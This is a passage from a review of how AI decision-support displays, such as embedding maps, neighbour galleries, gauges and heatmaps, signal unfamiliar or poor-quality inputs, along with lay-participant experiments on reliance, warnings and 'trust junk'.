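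Dimensionality reduction maps can also place a single foreign input inside a familiar cluster. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* (2018) moved one point from the cluster for the digit 8 far away in a random direction, and t-SNE placed it inside the nearest cluster, which was for the digit 0. Adding this one point also rearranged the clusters, so users can't rely on their positions either. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), some pictures of textures appeared in clusters of deer, trucks and cars, and a user who saw only the map would conclude that these inputs were familiar.

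That paper also offers a partial remedy, a score that measures how sensitive a dot's position is to small changes in the data. The score identified most of the misplaced textures, so a display could mark those dots as unreliable. *t-viSNE* (2020) lets analysts check the map against the original measurements, though few end users could do this or would want to. In its example, an analyst sees a malignant case among benign ones and suspects an error in the map. She selects the surrounding dots, compares their measurements, and finds that the cases really are similar.

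A dot's size and transparency can also show that its position is uncertain. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) draws an uncertain picture as a large, transparent circle and a typical one as a small, solid dot. In a map of six dog breeds, the uncertain pictures were often cropped or taken from an awkward angle. The encoding therefore also gives users some information about picture quality, which the display otherwise lacks.

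### Maps that keep distances, and maps made of pictures

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In the fraud example it preserved the outliers, but they dominated the picture. PCA can also hide an unusual case. If it reduces the length and width of moles to a single axis, it keeps the direction in which both increase together, because the training data vary most in that direction. The ordinary wide mole then lands 2.12 units from the centre, while the strange narrow mark lands exactly on the centre and looks typical. The same can happen when PCA reduces hundreds of features to two.

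ScatterUQ, whose outlier scale appeared earlier, is designed to limit the distortion by plotting far fewer points. Li and colleagues built it for distance-aware networks, which classify an input by its distance from a central example of each class. The user gets a small map for each input, rather than one map of all the data. Each map shows about ten training examples from the nearest class, or from the two nearest classes if the model is uncertain between them. The input appears in a panel on the left, with its predicted class and scores. When the user points at a dot, the matching training example appears on the right.

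A score of 1 means that the distances on a map are in the same order as in the original features. The small maps scored 0.94 with PCA, 0.85 with UMAP and 0.82 with t-SNE, while a single PCA map of all ten classes scored 0.80. The small maps are therefore better on average, but an average can hide errors in the distances that matter, which are those to the new case. In a map with 12 points, only 11 of the 66 distances involve the new case.

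The small maps can also be misleading when an input is unlike the training data. In their example, a model trained on clothing receives a handwritten 6, and the nearest class is sandals, probably because both have thin curves. The map shows the 6 some way from a group of sandals, which is useful if the user reads the gap correctly but also presents sandals as the natural comparison. If the software rescales the axes for each case, a slightly unusual sandal and a completely foreign object could appear equally far away. Fixed axes, or a ring enclosing 95% of the class, would make the distance meaningful.

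*OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach and made the large map easier to inspect. It runs t-SNE, then moves each dot to a cell in a grid while keeping the total movement small. Each cell can hold a thumbnail without overlap. Hue shows the predicted class, and three shades show the out-of-distribution score, with the darkest for the most unusual pictures. The user can zoom in, place training and test pictures side by side or in one grid, and see which parts of a picture influenced the prediction.

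A grid removes any remaining sign that a picture is isolated, because every cell touches the next one. A picture that t-SNE had left alone in an empty area would sit beside familiar ones, so the user has to rely on the shading and thumbnails instead. In one case study, the researchers added pictures of leopards to the test data of a model trained without any. The leopards appeared among the tigers, as t-SNE would be expected to place them. An expert found them because those regions were dark, and recognised the animals when he zoomed in.

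The case studies involved two machine learning experts and two eye doctors. While the researchers operated the system, the experts looked for reasons the model failed. One noticed that white dogs lay among white cats and that all the cats in the training data were light-coloured. After the team added 943 pictures to cover this and three similar gaps, accuracy on the animal pictures rose from 79.56% to 89.12%. The experts found the gaps by inspecting the test pictures, so the improvement on new data might be smaller.

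The doctors used the same method on scans of the retina, and accuracy rose from 90.47% to 94.53%. They also inspected a group of scans with high scores, checked 16 of the nearest training scans, and found that three had the wrong label, which a score alone would not have revealed. But the doctors were repairing a model, not deciding whether to follow its advice about a patient.

### A gauge, a colour or an icon

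A gauge shows one number on a scale, and an icon or colour usually shows only which side of a threshold the number is on. Users can read either in a second, and both fit on a phone, unlike a grid of two thousand pictures. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, argues that warnings should be unobtrusive because people want to use a model and not "get bogged down in caution messaging". But warnings must also attract enough attention to make people stop and think. An icon that appears only when there is a problem comes closest to meeting both requirements.

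A gauge doesn't show the reason for its reading, so users can't tell whether another photograph would help. If it averages several checks, it can also hide a severe fault. An input that scores 100 for sharpness, 100 for completeness and 10 for familiarity has an average of 70, which looks acceptable. Showing the name and score of the lowest-scoring check instead would avoid this and take up hardly any more space.

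Grouping scores by colour can also hide large differences and exaggerate small ones. One expert who used OoDAnalyzer set the boundaries between its three shades at 0.6 and 0.8, so scores of 0.61 and 0.79 have the same shade, while 0.79 and 0.81 have different ones. A continuous colour scale would show these differences more accurately, but people find it hard to match a shade to a number. Positions on a line are easier to compare, especially if the line also shows where most training cases fall.

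The meaning of a colour depends on what else is on the screen. In a skin app, green beside "benign" could mean that the photo is good or that the mole is harmless. Red beside "malignant" is ambiguous in the same way. The app would do better to keep red and green for the diagnosis, if it uses them at all, and to show whether the photo is adequate with a neutral colour and a label such as "photo quality".

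*DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a system that helps developers find unfamiliar texts in a large collection, uses a display that needs less arithmetic. Its icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some coloured, show what share of the texts exceeds the threshold. The paper cites earlier research in which people read icon arrays more accurately than pie charts or bar charts and needed less skill with numbers.

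An app could show how unusual an input is by drawing 100 symbols to represent the training cases and colouring three if 3% of those cases were at least as unusual as the input. Some users would mistake this for a 3% chance that the input is familiar, so the label would need testing.

A slider under the icon arrays lets the user change the threshold. Only two of the 24 programmers who tried the system moved it, and both returned it to the default. If people who understand machine learning keep the default, end users probably will too, so the developer's choice of default matters more than the slider.

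The score behind this display is 1 minus the model's highest softmax probability, so a strange text that the model classifies with 99% confidence gets a score of 0.01 and counts as familiar. Changing the icon cannot correct this, but the rest of the interface can partly compensate by grouping similar texts, showing the most common words in each group, and highlighting important words in individual texts.

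The highlighted words come from a general language model, not from the classifier that produced the score. They indicate what a text is about, but a user could easily mistake them for an explanation of why the classifier was unsure.

Song and colleagues also ran one of the few user studies in this area. Each programmer used the full system for one task and a reduced version for another. With the full system, they found an average of 3.54 kinds of unfamiliar text, compared with 1.25, and reported fewer wrong kinds (0.52 compared with 1.64). Along with these better results came higher confidence in their findings (6.17 compared with 5.04 out of 7). Both versions had the icon arrays and the slider, so the improvement came from the groups and the highlighted words, and the study did not test whether the gauge-like part helped.

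### Unfamiliar regions marked on the picture

A display can mark the faulty part of the input. Software could divide a photograph of a mole into squares, run the sharpness check on each, and shade the blurred ones. This would show the user whether the mole or only the background was out of focus. Similarly, an app that reads heart signals could grey out the seconds when the sensor lost contact. These marks tell users what to fix, but they will be wrong wherever the check is wrong. For example, the sharpness check might classify the smooth skin around a mole as blurred.

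Hornauer and Belagiannis, in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the idea to unfamiliar content. Their display colours the familiar regions of a picture blue and the unfamiliar regions red or yellow. It works with an existing classifier, which stays unchanged. A second network learns to draw the heatmap in these steps:

1. The researchers collect a large number of unfamiliar pictures.
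2. The classifier assigns each one to a class, rightly or wrongly.
3. The software finds the training picture in that class with the most similar features.
4. It subtracts the unfamiliar picture from this training picture, pixel by pixel. The difference is the heatmap that the second network should learn to draw.
5. For familiar pictures, the correct heatmap is zero everywhere.

The second network produces a heatmap for each new image, and the heatmap's average colour intensity is the out-of-distribution score. The heatmap and the score therefore always agree, whereas an explanation added afterwards may not match the score.

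The method did well as a detector. When the threshold let 95% of familiar pictures through, about 15% of unfamiliar ones also passed in the easiest test. In the hardest test, which had more classes and larger pictures, 55% passed. When an unfamiliar picture passed, users would see a mostly blue picture and be wrongly reassured.

The colours can also be less precise than they look. The second network receives only the classifier's features and predicted class, not the picture, and has to reconstruct where the differences lie. The subtraction weights every pixel equally, so a different background counts as much as a different animal. When Hornauer and Belagiannis tested landscapes and textures, the heatmap highlighted areas all over the image. For such inputs, it is no more useful than an ordinary warning.

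The brightness test is closer to the problem of a poor photograph. The heatmap was empty for an unaltered picture of a horse. At 2.5 times the normal brightness, most of the picture turned red and yellow, but the horse's head stayed blue. Lower contrast had a similar effect. A user could see that something was wrong with most of the picture, but not that the lighting was the cause. On a photograph of a mole, people might also mistake a red patch for cancer.

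### Parts that should be there

Xu-Darme and colleagues designed a display that uses the parts of an object to explain its judgement. Their method learns four or six recurring patterns for each class, without anyone naming them. For birds, these might correspond to wings, a tail and a beak. Given a new picture, the software looks for the patterns of the predicted class, outlines those it finds, and shows a training picture with the same part beside each. If the model predicts "bird" but the software finds none of these parts, the input is probably unfamiliar.

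The software counts a part as present or absent using another threshold. It calculates how many standard deviations the pattern's response is above or below its average in the training data, then converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is an average response. With the example threshold of 0.3, the display marks a part as absent if the response is more than about 0.85 standard deviations below average. If the responses follow a bell curve, the display would mark any given part as absent in about one in five ordinary pictures. A single "absent" mark is therefore weak evidence, but users may not realise this.

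The method checks for expected parts but not for additions. If a picture contained all the parts of a bird along with something absent from the model's training data, the display would show no problem. The method also suits birds better than skin moles, which have no obvious parts for a patient to check.

### Gaps and filled values

Missing values are easier to mark, because software can locate them exactly. *To Explore What Isn't There* (2020) describes how designers have coloured estimated values differently from recorded ones, or drawn missing values below a chart's axis.

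Experiments with charts suggest that showing missing data as a gap can mislead people. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which Song and Szafir tested bar charts and line graphs that highlighted estimates of the missing values, made them faint, or left them out. People rated the data as better and felt more confident when the charts highlighted the estimates, particularly those interpolated from neighbouring values. Breaks in a line lowered the ratings and could bias people's interpretation. According to *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021), leaving the values out also led to wrong answers about trends and comparisons.

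*Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) describes another experiment, with a different result, in which Sarma and colleagues asked people to estimate averages from charts with missing data. The probability that an average participant would rate their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 was 64% when the values were left missing, 52% when the chart filled them in with averages, and lower still when the chart showed how uncertain the filled-in values were. Confidence did not differ significantly when people judged trends.

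The results are hard to combine because the tasks and charts differed, but they all show that the same incomplete data can seem more or less trustworthy depending on how a designer draws them. High ratings alone are therefore not enough reason to highlight estimates. A better reason to mark missing values is that people gave wrong answers when those values were left out.

None of those studies involved advice from an AI system, and advice changes what users need to know. A blank beside "age" shows that the patient left the field empty, but it hides the number that the model used instead. A line such as "Age: not given. The model used 47" shows both. If the software also calculates the diagnosis for ages 20 and 80, the user can see whether the missing value matters. For one patient the diagnosis might be the same at every age, and a warning would only distract the user.

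### What would have to change for end users

OoDAnalyzer and DeepLens are tools for improving models. A developer who sees that the training data has no leopards can add 400 pictures of them and retrain the model. An end user can't do that, and instead needs to know whether to take another photograph, fill in a field, ignore the answer or ask a person. ScatterUQ comes closer to meeting this need, because it shows one input at a time and its intended users include people who make decisions with a model's output. But its designers based their goals on interviews with machine learning engineers, and its suggestion for other users is to be careful with the prediction.

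A version for end users would need simpler words, a sensible default threshold and a clear next step. It would also need to work for people who can't see how an input differs from its neighbours. The eye doctors could see that a scan contained small cavities without swelling, but a patient would see only two grey pictures. Galleries and maps with thumbnails also raise a privacy problem, because the training pictures may show other patients. A developer could use pictures from people who have agreed to have them shown, but those might not be the pictures nearest to the user's input.

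None of these designs would reveal a change like the end of the dengue outbreak. Showing such a change requires a display that covers more than one case. *Healthy skepticism in AI* suggests small charts that track a model's predictions and performance over time and that people with little experience of charts can understand. Such a chart would depend on someone collecting the correct diagnoses after the tool gave its advice.

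These papers mostly show that a display can be built, not that it improves decisions. Hornauer and Belagiannis measured how well their heatmaps detected unfamiliar pictures, and Li and colleagues left testing ScatterUQ with users to future work. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of retrained models. In the other two studies, by Olson and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, participants searched collections for differences. None of the five studies tested whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice about a single case.

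The table below is therefore a judgement about what each design can show, not a summary of measured effects. Irrelevant data are the hardest to show, because an input such as a photograph of the wrong mole can still be sharp, complete and typical.

| Design | Poor quality | Missing values | Irrelevant to the question | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a histogram | Visible only if sharpness or noise has its own chart | Hidden if the software fills in an average | Hidden if each value is ordinary | Shows one extreme value; hides odd combinations |
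| Gallery of neighbours | Visible if the neighbours are clearly sharper | Hidden; may match on an invented value | Shows a carpet; hides the wrong mole | Visible if the user can see the difference or the display shows distances |
| Flat map | Hidden unless the dots also show uncertainty | Hidden | A foreign object may land in a familiar cluster | Unreliable with t-SNE and UMAP; better on small PCA maps |
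| Gauge, colour or icon | Visible if the software checks for it, but needs a label to name the fault | Visible if the software counts blanks, but not which ones | Mostly hidden | As good as the score; gives no reason |
| Marks on the input | Shows where the fault is | Shows which values are missing, and can show what the model assumed | May mark a foreign object; hides the wrong mole | Shows unfamiliar regions or absent parts, not always accurately |

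## Experiments with lay participants on unfamiliar inputs

An input display is worth adding only if people miss unfamiliar inputs without it. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of case, giving it cases of both that kind and another, and recording how people use its advice. Some experiments also add a message or a score to see whether it helps. Most participants were online workers paid a few dollars, and nobody's health, money or freedom depended on their answers.

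### Whether people notice without help

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In the first two, participants read seven facts about a US defendant, including age, race and criminal record. They predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release (the pretrial task) or reoffend within two years (the reoffending task). In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

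The researchers made some cases unfamiliar by keeping them out of the training data. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only from those aged 26 or over, and the biography model only from texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones, in which the defendant was younger or the text was shorter. The screen did not indicate which cases were unfamiliar.

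The table shows how often people and the AI were right when each worked alone.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI was less accurate on unfamiliar cases in every task. On young defendants, it did little better than a coin toss. An ordinary change in users' data might reduce accuracy less, because Liu and colleagues chose the dividing lines between familiar and unfamiliar cases, and one of five random samples, to make the drop as large as possible.

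The participants worked in six groups of 216. One group had no help. Two groups practised with the AI's predictions and explanations but judged the twenty cases alone. The other three saw the AI's prediction beside each case, with the important facts or words highlighted.

At first sight, people seemed to notice the unfamiliar defendants. In the pretrial task, all six groups agreed with the AI about ten points less often when the defendant was young. Four of the six groups also agreed with it less often about young defendants in the reoffending task.

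But three of the groups couldn't see the AI's predictions while they judged, so they had no advice to distrust. Their answers matched the AI's less often when the defendant was young. The drop may reflect a difference in how people and the model judge young defendants rather than suspicion of an unfamiliar input. In the reoffending task, the two groups without a significant drop were among the three that could see the advice.

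On unfamiliar cases, which the AI had not learned to handle, people who saw its predictions without a display of data adequacy gave the same wrong answers as the AI more often than people who had no help. The difference was significant for all three advised groups in the pretrial and biography tasks, and for two of the three in the reoffending task.

The advice was not harmful overall, though. In the two defendant tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. In the biography task, seeing the AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, even on short texts, where the AI was still eight percentage points more accurate than people working alone. A warning that discouraged people from following the AI's advice on short biographies could have made their answers less accurate.

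People also behaved differently in the biography task, agreeing with the AI slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar texts than on the familiar ones, although the difference was under four points and significant in only one group. This increase does not indicate overreliance, because in five of the six groups people agreed with correct predictions significantly more often on the unfamiliar texts, while their agreement with wrong predictions changed significantly in only one.

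Liu and colleagues suggest that a long biography makes people confident enough to overrule the AI when it is right, while a short one leaves them less sure. In a pilot study that gives this some support, 15 students felt more confident about professions than about defendants because they thought the biographies contained enough information and the court records did not. But the main experiment did not measure confidence case by case, so this explanation remains a guess.

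Counting how often people agree with an AI also misses how much they disagree. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move from the AI's prediction. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues did this in three experiments on prediction tasks, reported in *Warnings and Endorsements* (working version 2024). They expected people to adjust the AI's predictions by similar amounts for every case, when the adjustments should be larger for unfamiliar ones.

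Suppose the AI's predictions are too high by 2 on familiar cases and by 10 on unfamiliar ones. A person who can't tell the cases apart might subtract 6 from every prediction, which would leave each one off by 4. Someone who saw only one kind of case could learn the right amount to subtract.

In the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases made predictions that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible one than those of participants who saw only one kind. People who saw only unfamiliar cases did much better than those who saw a mixture, so the main difficulty was changing the size of the adjustment from one case to the next. A display that identifies the unfamiliar cases could help with that.

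### Showing people how the model works

Designers often hope that people will catch a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Four groups also had help from a model, and the fifth had none. The model used only floor area and number of bathrooms for two of the four groups, and all eight facts for the other two. One group in each pair could see how much weight the model gave each fact (a transparent model), while the other saw only the model's predicted price (a black box).

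The researchers chose the apartments so that all four groups saw the same predicted price for eleven of the twelve. Any difference in behaviour on those eleven therefore came from how the screen presented the model.

After practising on ten apartments, participants priced twelve test apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The first ten test apartments were ordinary, and the last two were unusual. One of these had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

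The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. It priced the invented apartment at $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom. Three bathrooms may be normal in a large apartment, and 726 square feet is normal for a small one, but the combination was strange, as it was for the long, narrow mole in the earlier example.

People who could see the $350,000 weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box, although the researchers had expected them to catch this mistake more easily. The group with the transparent two-fact model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. The result held when 750 new participants saw prices closer to the American average. The model predicted $150,000 for the invented apartment, and the new group with the transparent two-fact model estimated $146,000.

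The other unusual apartment was real, so the researchers could compare participants' estimates with its sale price. People without a model were more accurate than people with one. Among those with a model, those who could see its weights were less accurate than those who couldn't, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

On the ten ordinary apartments, by contrast, people with a model did better than people without one, and would have done better still by accepting its prices. The best strategy was to follow the model on these ten and then overrule it on the other two. Teaching people to trust the model more in general, or less, would have helped with one set of apartments and hurt with the other.

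Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm that the visible weights caused. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see two simple weights were good at guessing the price the model would predict, so they had its mistaken figure in mind before they made their own estimate. The other is that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

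The results of a third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, fit both explanations. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Those with a transparent model were no longer measurably worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. They had already looked at the apartments without distraction and had their own estimates as anchors.

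The experiments used only two unusual apartments, always shown last, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. The researchers also counted any large departure from the model's price as a correction, whatever the participant's reason. The experiments therefore show that visible weights can make people less likely to correct a mistake, but not how often this happens with other models.

Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which let participants explore a model more actively. They could use sliders or menus to change a defendant's details and see whether the prediction changed. In the biography task, they could delete words. Sessions took about 12 minutes with these tools, compared with 7 without them.

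People who used the tools were not significantly more accurate than people who saw fixed highlights, or significantly less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group that had the tools throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more than the group with fixed highlights. In the two defendant tasks, people who used the tools were still more likely to describe the AI's help as useful, so a satisfaction survey would have overstated the tools' benefit.

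The sliders may also have directed attention to the wrong facts. In the pretrial task, people who had used them were more likely to name age and type of offence among the three facts that most influenced their answers, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three facts most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, slider users named race and sex more often, which led Liu and colleagues to warn that interactive explanations could reinforce existing biases.

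The extra attention to age is notable because age was what made some of the defendants unfamiliar to the pretrial model, which had not been trained on anyone under 25. Participants could move the age slider and see how the prediction changed, but they couldn't see whether the model had enough training data to use that age well. Shading the slider below 25 would have shown them the gap.

### Telling people that a case is unusual

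Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether distraction was part of the problem in their fourth experiment, which included the remaining 800 or so participants. They no longer asked people to guess what price the model would predict, and they showed some participants a message saying that the unusual apartments might be outliers (cases unlike most others). Among participants who didn't get the message, those who could see the model's weights were again less able to correct its large mistakes. The message eliminated this disadvantage.

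This suggests that people can use information about the model without overlooking the case, as long as something draws their attention to the case. It also suggests that anchoring isn't the whole explanation, since the harm returned even though participants didn't have to guess the model's price. But a display can remove the gap between two groups without bringing either one close to the right answer, and there was no right answer to check against here because the apartment was invented and never had a sale price.

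DiSorbo and colleagues measured the benefit of a warning more directly, because their tasks had a best possible prediction for comparison. In their second experiment, a warning appeared when a case's values were outliers. They also tested an endorsement that appeared when the values were typical of the training data. The table gives the average reduction in people's distance from the best prediction.

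| Message | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on unfamiliar cases | 35% |
| Endorsement on familiar cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

An endorsement helps even though people could infer from the absence of a warning that a case is familiar. People who see only one message have to notice when it is absent and remember what that means, whereas having both gives every case an explicit label. If the two messages reduced errors independently, the combined reduction would be 53%, because 0.65 × 0.72 leaves 47% of the original distance. The actual reduction was close to that, at 49%, so the endorsement still added a good deal when people already had the warning.

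The labels solved only part of the problem. In the first experiment, people given mixed cases made errors 2.4 to 2.8 times as large as those of people given one kind of case. Halving those errors would still leave them 20% to 40% larger than the other group's. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that people who know a case is unfamiliar may still not know how much to adjust.

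In a third experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues added "fringeliers", their term for cases with values just outside the range of the training data. These cases are a hard test for any display with a threshold, because a value just beyond the limit may be no more problematic for the model than one just inside it. They report that the warnings and endorsements still worked.

Software can easily check the range of each value, and the check is easy to explain to users. But like a row of histograms, it misses odd combinations of values, so it would probably have approved the three-bathroom apartment, the case that most needed a warning.

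In the apartment experiment, the researchers picked the unusual cases themselves, so the warning was always justified. Real detectors make mistakes, and when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most warnings can be wrong. Someone who checks several flagged photographs and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings. Neither set of experiments shows how long warnings would keep helping users after repeated false alarms.

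The third apartment experiment also suggests an alternative that doesn't require a detector. When people made their own estimates before they saw the model, showing its weights no longer did measurable harm, even though no message told them which apartments were unusual. The researchers did not compare this procedure with the warning in a single experiment, so they can't say which works better. Asking for an estimate first also takes time, and it only helps people who can make a reasonable one. A patient asked to diagnose a mole before seeing the app's answer might have nothing useful to compare it with.

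### Showing how familiar an input is

Park and colleagues tested their 0-to-100 "confidence score" instead of a message. The score is high when an input resembles the training data. In the 2021 study, 192 online workers looked at simulated results from tests for skin cancer, lung disease and Parkinson's disease. They saw photographs, listened to recordings or looked at graphs of movement. The skin photographs matched the skin tone that each participant had reported.

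Each participant went through 24 scenarios, which covered every combination of the three kinds of data, high or low familiarity, a positive or negative result, and the presence or absence of the score. After each scenario, participants rated how much they trusted the result and said whether they would be willing to make a medical decision based on it.

These results record what participants said they would do. Nobody had to choose between booking an appointment and staying at home, and there was no right or wrong choice. Participants also knew that the data weren't theirs. The study can therefore show whether people paid attention to the score and what they said they would do because of it, but not whether the score helped them reject wrong advice.

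The score affected trust more than it affected willingness to act. Park and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.393 for trust and 0.178 for willingness, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). The effect was also stronger for photographs than for recordings or movement graphs, perhaps because people could judge for themselves whether a photograph looked suitable.

The score had a smaller effect on participants' stated willingness for negative results (0.100) than for positive ones (0.258). Yet a warning could matter more for negative results, because wrong reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm. A wrong "benign" result for a mole may delay treatment, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary appointment.

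The researchers conclude that people trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. This is hard to confirm from their figures, which give the size of the effect on trust (0.475 for familiar inputs and 0.317 for unfamiliar ones) but not its direction. If trust had gone up in one case and down in the other, the overall effect would be about (0.475 − 0.317) / 2, or 0.08. The reported overall effect is 0.393, close to the average of the two, which suggests that trust moved in the same direction in both cases.

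There are two possible explanations for this. The analysis may have counted any change in the expected direction as positive, so that lower trust in unfamiliar inputs added to the total. Or trust may have risen for unfamiliar inputs too, just because the screen showed a score. The main text supports both explanations, since it also describes trust as generally higher when the score was present. If the first is correct, the score helped people discriminate between inputs, but if the second is correct, it made them more trusting of results they had good reason to doubt.

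The study could also have encouraged too much trust by giving the model's accuracy as 90% on every screen, which kept this information the same across scenarios. That figure wouldn't hold for unfamiliar inputs, so a low score appeared alongside a claim that contradicted it. A real app that used the score would do better to remove the accuracy figure whenever the score was low.

After the scenarios for each kind of data, Park and colleagues also tested whether people had learned what makes an input suitable. Participants saw five new examples and picked the ones they thought would get a high score. The researchers compared their choices with the correct ones by using the Jaccard index. If A is the set of examples a participant picked and B is the set they should have picked, the index is

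|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

so a perfect selection scores 1. If three of the examples are suitable and someone picks two of them plus an unsuitable one, the selection scores 2/4, or 0.5.

The averages were 0.75 for photographs, 0.66 for recordings and 0.64 for movement graphs. The researchers take this as evidence of learning, but they did not test participants before the scenarios or include a comparison group that had never seen the scores. Participants might have done just as well at the start, particularly with photographs, where a mismatch can be obvious.

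The index can also make weak performance look good. If three of the five examples were suitable, a participant who picked all five would score 0.60 without distinguishing between them. The results for recordings and movement graphs would then be only slightly better. In a stronger test, people would judge inputs before and after using the score, and the inputs would include lesion photographs from an unfamiliar source, which were also difficult for the detectors in the same paper.

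### Where the results agree and where they clash

In all the experiments, people given unfamiliar inputs without a warning used the AI's advice imperfectly, but the direction of the error varied. People agreed with the AI less often on young defendants and slightly more often on short biographies, while participants in *Warnings and Endorsements* treated familiar and unfamiliar cases too similarly.

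Part of this conflict comes from what the researchers measured. People can reject advice more often on unfamiliar cases and still not reject it often enough, so agreement can fall even when people adjust too little. The rest may depend on what makes the input unfamiliar. A short text gives both the person and the model less information, and people may reasonably rely more on the model when their own judgement is weaker. But when an apartment has too many bathrooms, a person who looks carefully can notice a problem that the model can't detect.

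This affects what a warning should say. For the apartment, the warning may only need to point out the odd combination and let people use their own knowledge. For the biography, a warning alone might lead people to reject advice that is still better than their own guess. They would need to know how accurate the model is on short texts, or where to find more information about the person.

Information about the case helped people in these experiments, but information about the model did not. In some of the apartment experiments, showing people the model's weights made them worse at correcting a large mistake it had made; in others, it made no measurable difference. The harm occurred when people saw the model before they had properly considered the apartment, and disappeared when they priced the apartment first or read a message about it. Liu and colleagues' interactive tools, which provided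 no such prompt, also did not improve decisions.

The clearest evidence for a display comes from messages about cases described by a few readable facts. A person who is told that a floor area or an age is unusual can see what the message refers to. Park and colleagues' study is closer to the skin app because it used photographs and sounds, but it recorded only what people said they would do. These experiments don't show whether a patient would reject a wrong diagnosis after a warning about a photograph that looks ordinary.

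## Displays that raise confidence without improving judgement

A display can make people more willing to follow an AI system without making the system more accurate or helping them notice its mistakes. The resulting rise in trust or agreement is unwarranted confidence. This can happen even when every fact on the screen is correct, as it was in the experiment that shows the effect most clearly.

### Correct facts about an unfair model

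Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law in the United States. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It ignores grades, test scores and everything else in the records of 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997.

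The unfair model is right 93.7% of the time, but 94.8% of the candidates passed, so a rule that passed everybody would be right more often. The model differs from that rule only in failing Black men. It makes 11 more mistakes per 1,000 candidates, so more of the Black men in the data must have passed than failed.

"Trust junk" is material that makes a display more persuasive without helping anyone assess the model. To measure its effect, Correll and colleagues asked 83 online workers to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note about the computer scientists who had developed the model. One group of 28 saw nothing more. A group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics, along with histograms showing where the candidate's scores fell among everyone else's and short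 profiles of the three most similar past candidates.

| | Profile and prediction only | Accuracy figures added | Histograms and similar candidates also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | 69.5% (both groups together) | 82.6% |
| Trust (questionnaire total) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (questionnaire total) | 26.4 (both groups together) | 26.4 (both groups together) | 34.2 |
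| Fairness across race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The model was the same throughout, so nothing about it justified the higher ratings. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

Correll and colleagues also report more overreliance in the group that saw everything, at 89.3% "of errors" compared with 75.3%. If this means that people followed 89.3% of the model's wrong predictions, very few of the eight predictions can have been wrong. Let w be the share of predictions that were wrong and o the share of those that people followed. Agreement and accuracy both include the right predictions that people followed, so the difference between them is

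wo − w(1 − o) = w(2o − 1)

Across all groups, people agreed with the model 73.9% of the time and were right 66.6% of the time. If the 89.3% figure were the share of the model's mistakes that people agreed with, the average across groups would be about 80%, and the model would have been wrong on about 12% of profiles, or one in eight. With so few people, a gap of 14 points on a single profile would probably not be statistically significant, but the paper reports a significant effect. The figure more likely means that 89.3% of people's own mistakes came from agreeing with the model. In that case it partly restates the rise in agreement, because someone who always agrees can't make any other kind of mistake.

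The paper gives accuracy only for the three groups together, so it doesn't show how much the extra agreement reduced accuracy. But it does show that people who saw more were less likely to notice what was wrong. Among the 28 who saw least, 12 mentioned problems with race or gender when they described the model in their own words, and 8 said that important information was missing. Fewer people in the other two groups did either. Nobody worked out the model's rule, and only three people, one in each group, got part of it.

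Histograms and similar past cases are also common input displays. They can show a user that a candidate is typical of the training data, as most of these candidates would be. But a model with a bad rule can still misjudge a typical candidate. People seem to have treated information about the input as evidence about the model.

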